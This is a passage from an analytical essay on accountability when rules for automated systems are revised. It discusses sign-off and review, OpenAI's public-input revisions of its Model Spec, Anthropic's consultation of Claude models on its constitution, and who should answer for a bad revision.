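Li and colleagues argue that a person who signs off needs evidence, time and the power to act, and otherwise risks taking the blame for failures they had little control over. They also describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. An institution that can't shift responsibility to its software shouldn't be able to shift it to the nearest employee either.

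A manager who signs "I have reviewed this" without doing so makes a false statement, and shares responsibility for the result if they were free to refuse. How much they share depends on the consequences they would have faced for refusing. If the director punishes delay, the director bears more of the blame for designing a review that nobody could carry out.

Adding a person to a decision can lower accuracy, though a director who argues that a hurried check is better than none has some evidence. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Li and colleagues cite, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. A hurried signature also creates a problem that accuracy scores don't measure, because everyone else in the agency will treat the revision as reviewed.

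The form could therefore offer "not reviewed" as a third answer besides "approve" and "reject". That answer would leave the old objective in place, and the director would see how many revisions had received it. If the number kept growing, the agency would have to hire reviewers, accept fewer proposals or openly delegate some of the decisions.

### How OpenAI revises its Model Spec

AI developers face the same questions when they revise the documents that govern their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and tests them against it, so the Spec works much like a very long rubric.

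Like Yang's stack, OpenAI's Model Spec has layers of authority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and defaults that they can. Some defaults, such as tone, can shift with the context, while others, such as truthfulness, change only on explicit instruction so that they don't "quietly drift". OpenAI's highest goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously by deciding for themselves which instructions are good for society.

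OpenAI revised the Spec in February 2025, adding more explicit support for intellectual freedom and a fuller account of when models should refuse requests. The revision drew on feedback about the first version, alignment research and experience with deployed models. At the time, OpenAI was also running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a more developed attempt to use public input. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. It agreed with people about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy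 theories.

OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated loop, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. In the other loop, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported those changes. The researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated loop missed. But a researcher can't read responses from millions of people.

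The automated loop has most of the parts of the agency's loop: a measured gap, a proposer and an outer standard (agreement with the crowd). Its weak point is that the same ranking model identified the gaps and scored the remedies. A new sentence could score well because it suited that model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different base model might give different results. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the 80% agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Spec, and running the same model without the Spec would show how much.

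The participants had no part in approving the result. They ranked answers that OpenAI had selected or generated, without reviewing the Spec itself, and OpenAI didn't ask them afterward whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations, along with a concern that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, which to defer and which to set aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. They had a reasonable case for not simply adopting the participants' views. Someone judging a single political message has no reason to consider the effects of a system writing millions of them, but the reviewers did consider mass manipulation. They also weighed product changes already under way, which concern the company more than the public. OpenAI disclosed its methods, its dataset,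 and the changes it adopted and rejected, so outsiders can at least examine where the company departed from the participants' views.

By March 2026, dozens of people had contributed text to the Spec and anyone at OpenAI could propose a change. OpenAI described final approval as the job of "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders". The company also said that when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Sometimes the Spec will be at fault, but editing it can also move the target to fit what training produced, so the reason for each such edit needs to be on record.

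In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new structure for the Spec, built on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, avoid causing harm, be honest, help people decide and act for themselves, and take care in their work. According to OpenAI, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

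Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found it similar in substance. In one notable change, OpenAI lowered the authority of the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. The principle moved from the highest level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted this, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already do. A reviewer who compared only the principle's wording could have missed that users can now override it, but OpenAI listed the change in a public changelog.

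The new Spec also covers the central difficulty of an AI that helps people decide what they want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model may raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but must wait for the user to choose, even if it can predict what the user would choose after reflecting. OpenAI extends the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself, including those in the Spec. Under this approach, the agency's software would tell the manager that 0.4 seems closer to the manager's stated priorities and keep working under 0.7 until the manager agreed.

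### How Anthropic consulted its models

*Claude's new constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked earlier versions of its model Claude for input on the document that describes Claude's intended values and behaviour. This goes further than asking a model to draft proposals from human rankings. Anthropic also consulted outside experts, and expects to do both again for future versions.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. A later copy of the text identifies Amanda Askell as the primary author, who wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith as the author of significant parts of many sections. The constitution describes itself as a statement of Anthropic's intentions and as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. Although the models contributed, the document belongs to Anthropic, which has the authority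 to change it.

Consulting the models makes practical sense because they will have to apply the text and may notice conflicting passages or unclear instructions. Their approval is harder to interpret. Claude uses the constitution to generate training data for its successors, so each model consulted may have learned its values from an earlier version.

A model quoted in a digest of an Anthropic model card, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, raised this problem when asked whether it endorsed the constitution. It said that the document, or something like it, had presumably shaped it, and asked, "How much can my 'yes' mean?" An objection may be more informative than a yes, because it goes against the training. According to the digest, three Claude models most often named the same weakest point, which was that the constitution calls for deference to human oversight while also expressing the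 hope that the model will agree with the reasons. But a model can also learn to criticise in order to seem independent, so an objection is best judged on its argument.

In its announcement, Anthropic confirmed that it had asked for the models' input, but didn't list their comments or the changes it made in response. OpenAI's account of its 2025 study gives more detail, so readers can compare what participants preferred with what the company adopted. Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI about who did the writing, because it lists the authors. Neither company's account of its process names the person who would be accountable for a bad revision.

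### Who takes part and who answers

One reason to involve more people is that they know things the agency's records of processing times don't show, such as a claimant missing rent because of a three-week delay. Another is fairness, because changing the weight shifts burdens from one group to another, and those groups have no other way to influence the manager. OpenAI similarly justifies its public studies by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

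However, participation doesn't guarantee influence. Whoever chooses the prompts and participants and summarises the answers has much of the agenda-setting power described earlier. The 1,000 people in OpenAI's study had to be able to read English, and the company acknowledges that this and other criteria biased the sample. Averages can also hide the views of the groups that most need to be heard. If 90% of claimants have routine files and want faster decisions, a simple vote will favour speed even if the other 10% suffer nearly all the serious errors.

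Wider participation also takes time. A three-month consultation is reasonable for a change to the agency's mission, but not for a faulty weight that is causing wrongful refusals every day. In urgent cases, the agency could let the manager restore the last fully reviewed weight immediately and hold the consultation afterwards.

Sharing approval among several people can also weaken responsibility. Suppose one reviewer, who knows that nobody else will check, finds half of all serious flaws, and an agency replaces this person with a committee of five. If each member independently finds 30% of the flaws, the committee finds 83%. But if each member relies on the others and finds only 10%, the committee finds 41%, which is worse than the single reviewer, even though five signatures make the review look more thorough.

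OpenAI considers a wide group of contributors necessary because nobody can keep all the model's behaviours and their consequences in mind, and reports that real consensus is often possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely. That is a good reason to gather comments from many people, but they don't all need to share the final decision. The agency could invite comments from claimants, caseworkers and even the software, publish the main objections, and have one named manager decide and give reasons for rejecting any of them. That manager would need enough time to read the objections and the authority to leave the weight unchanged.
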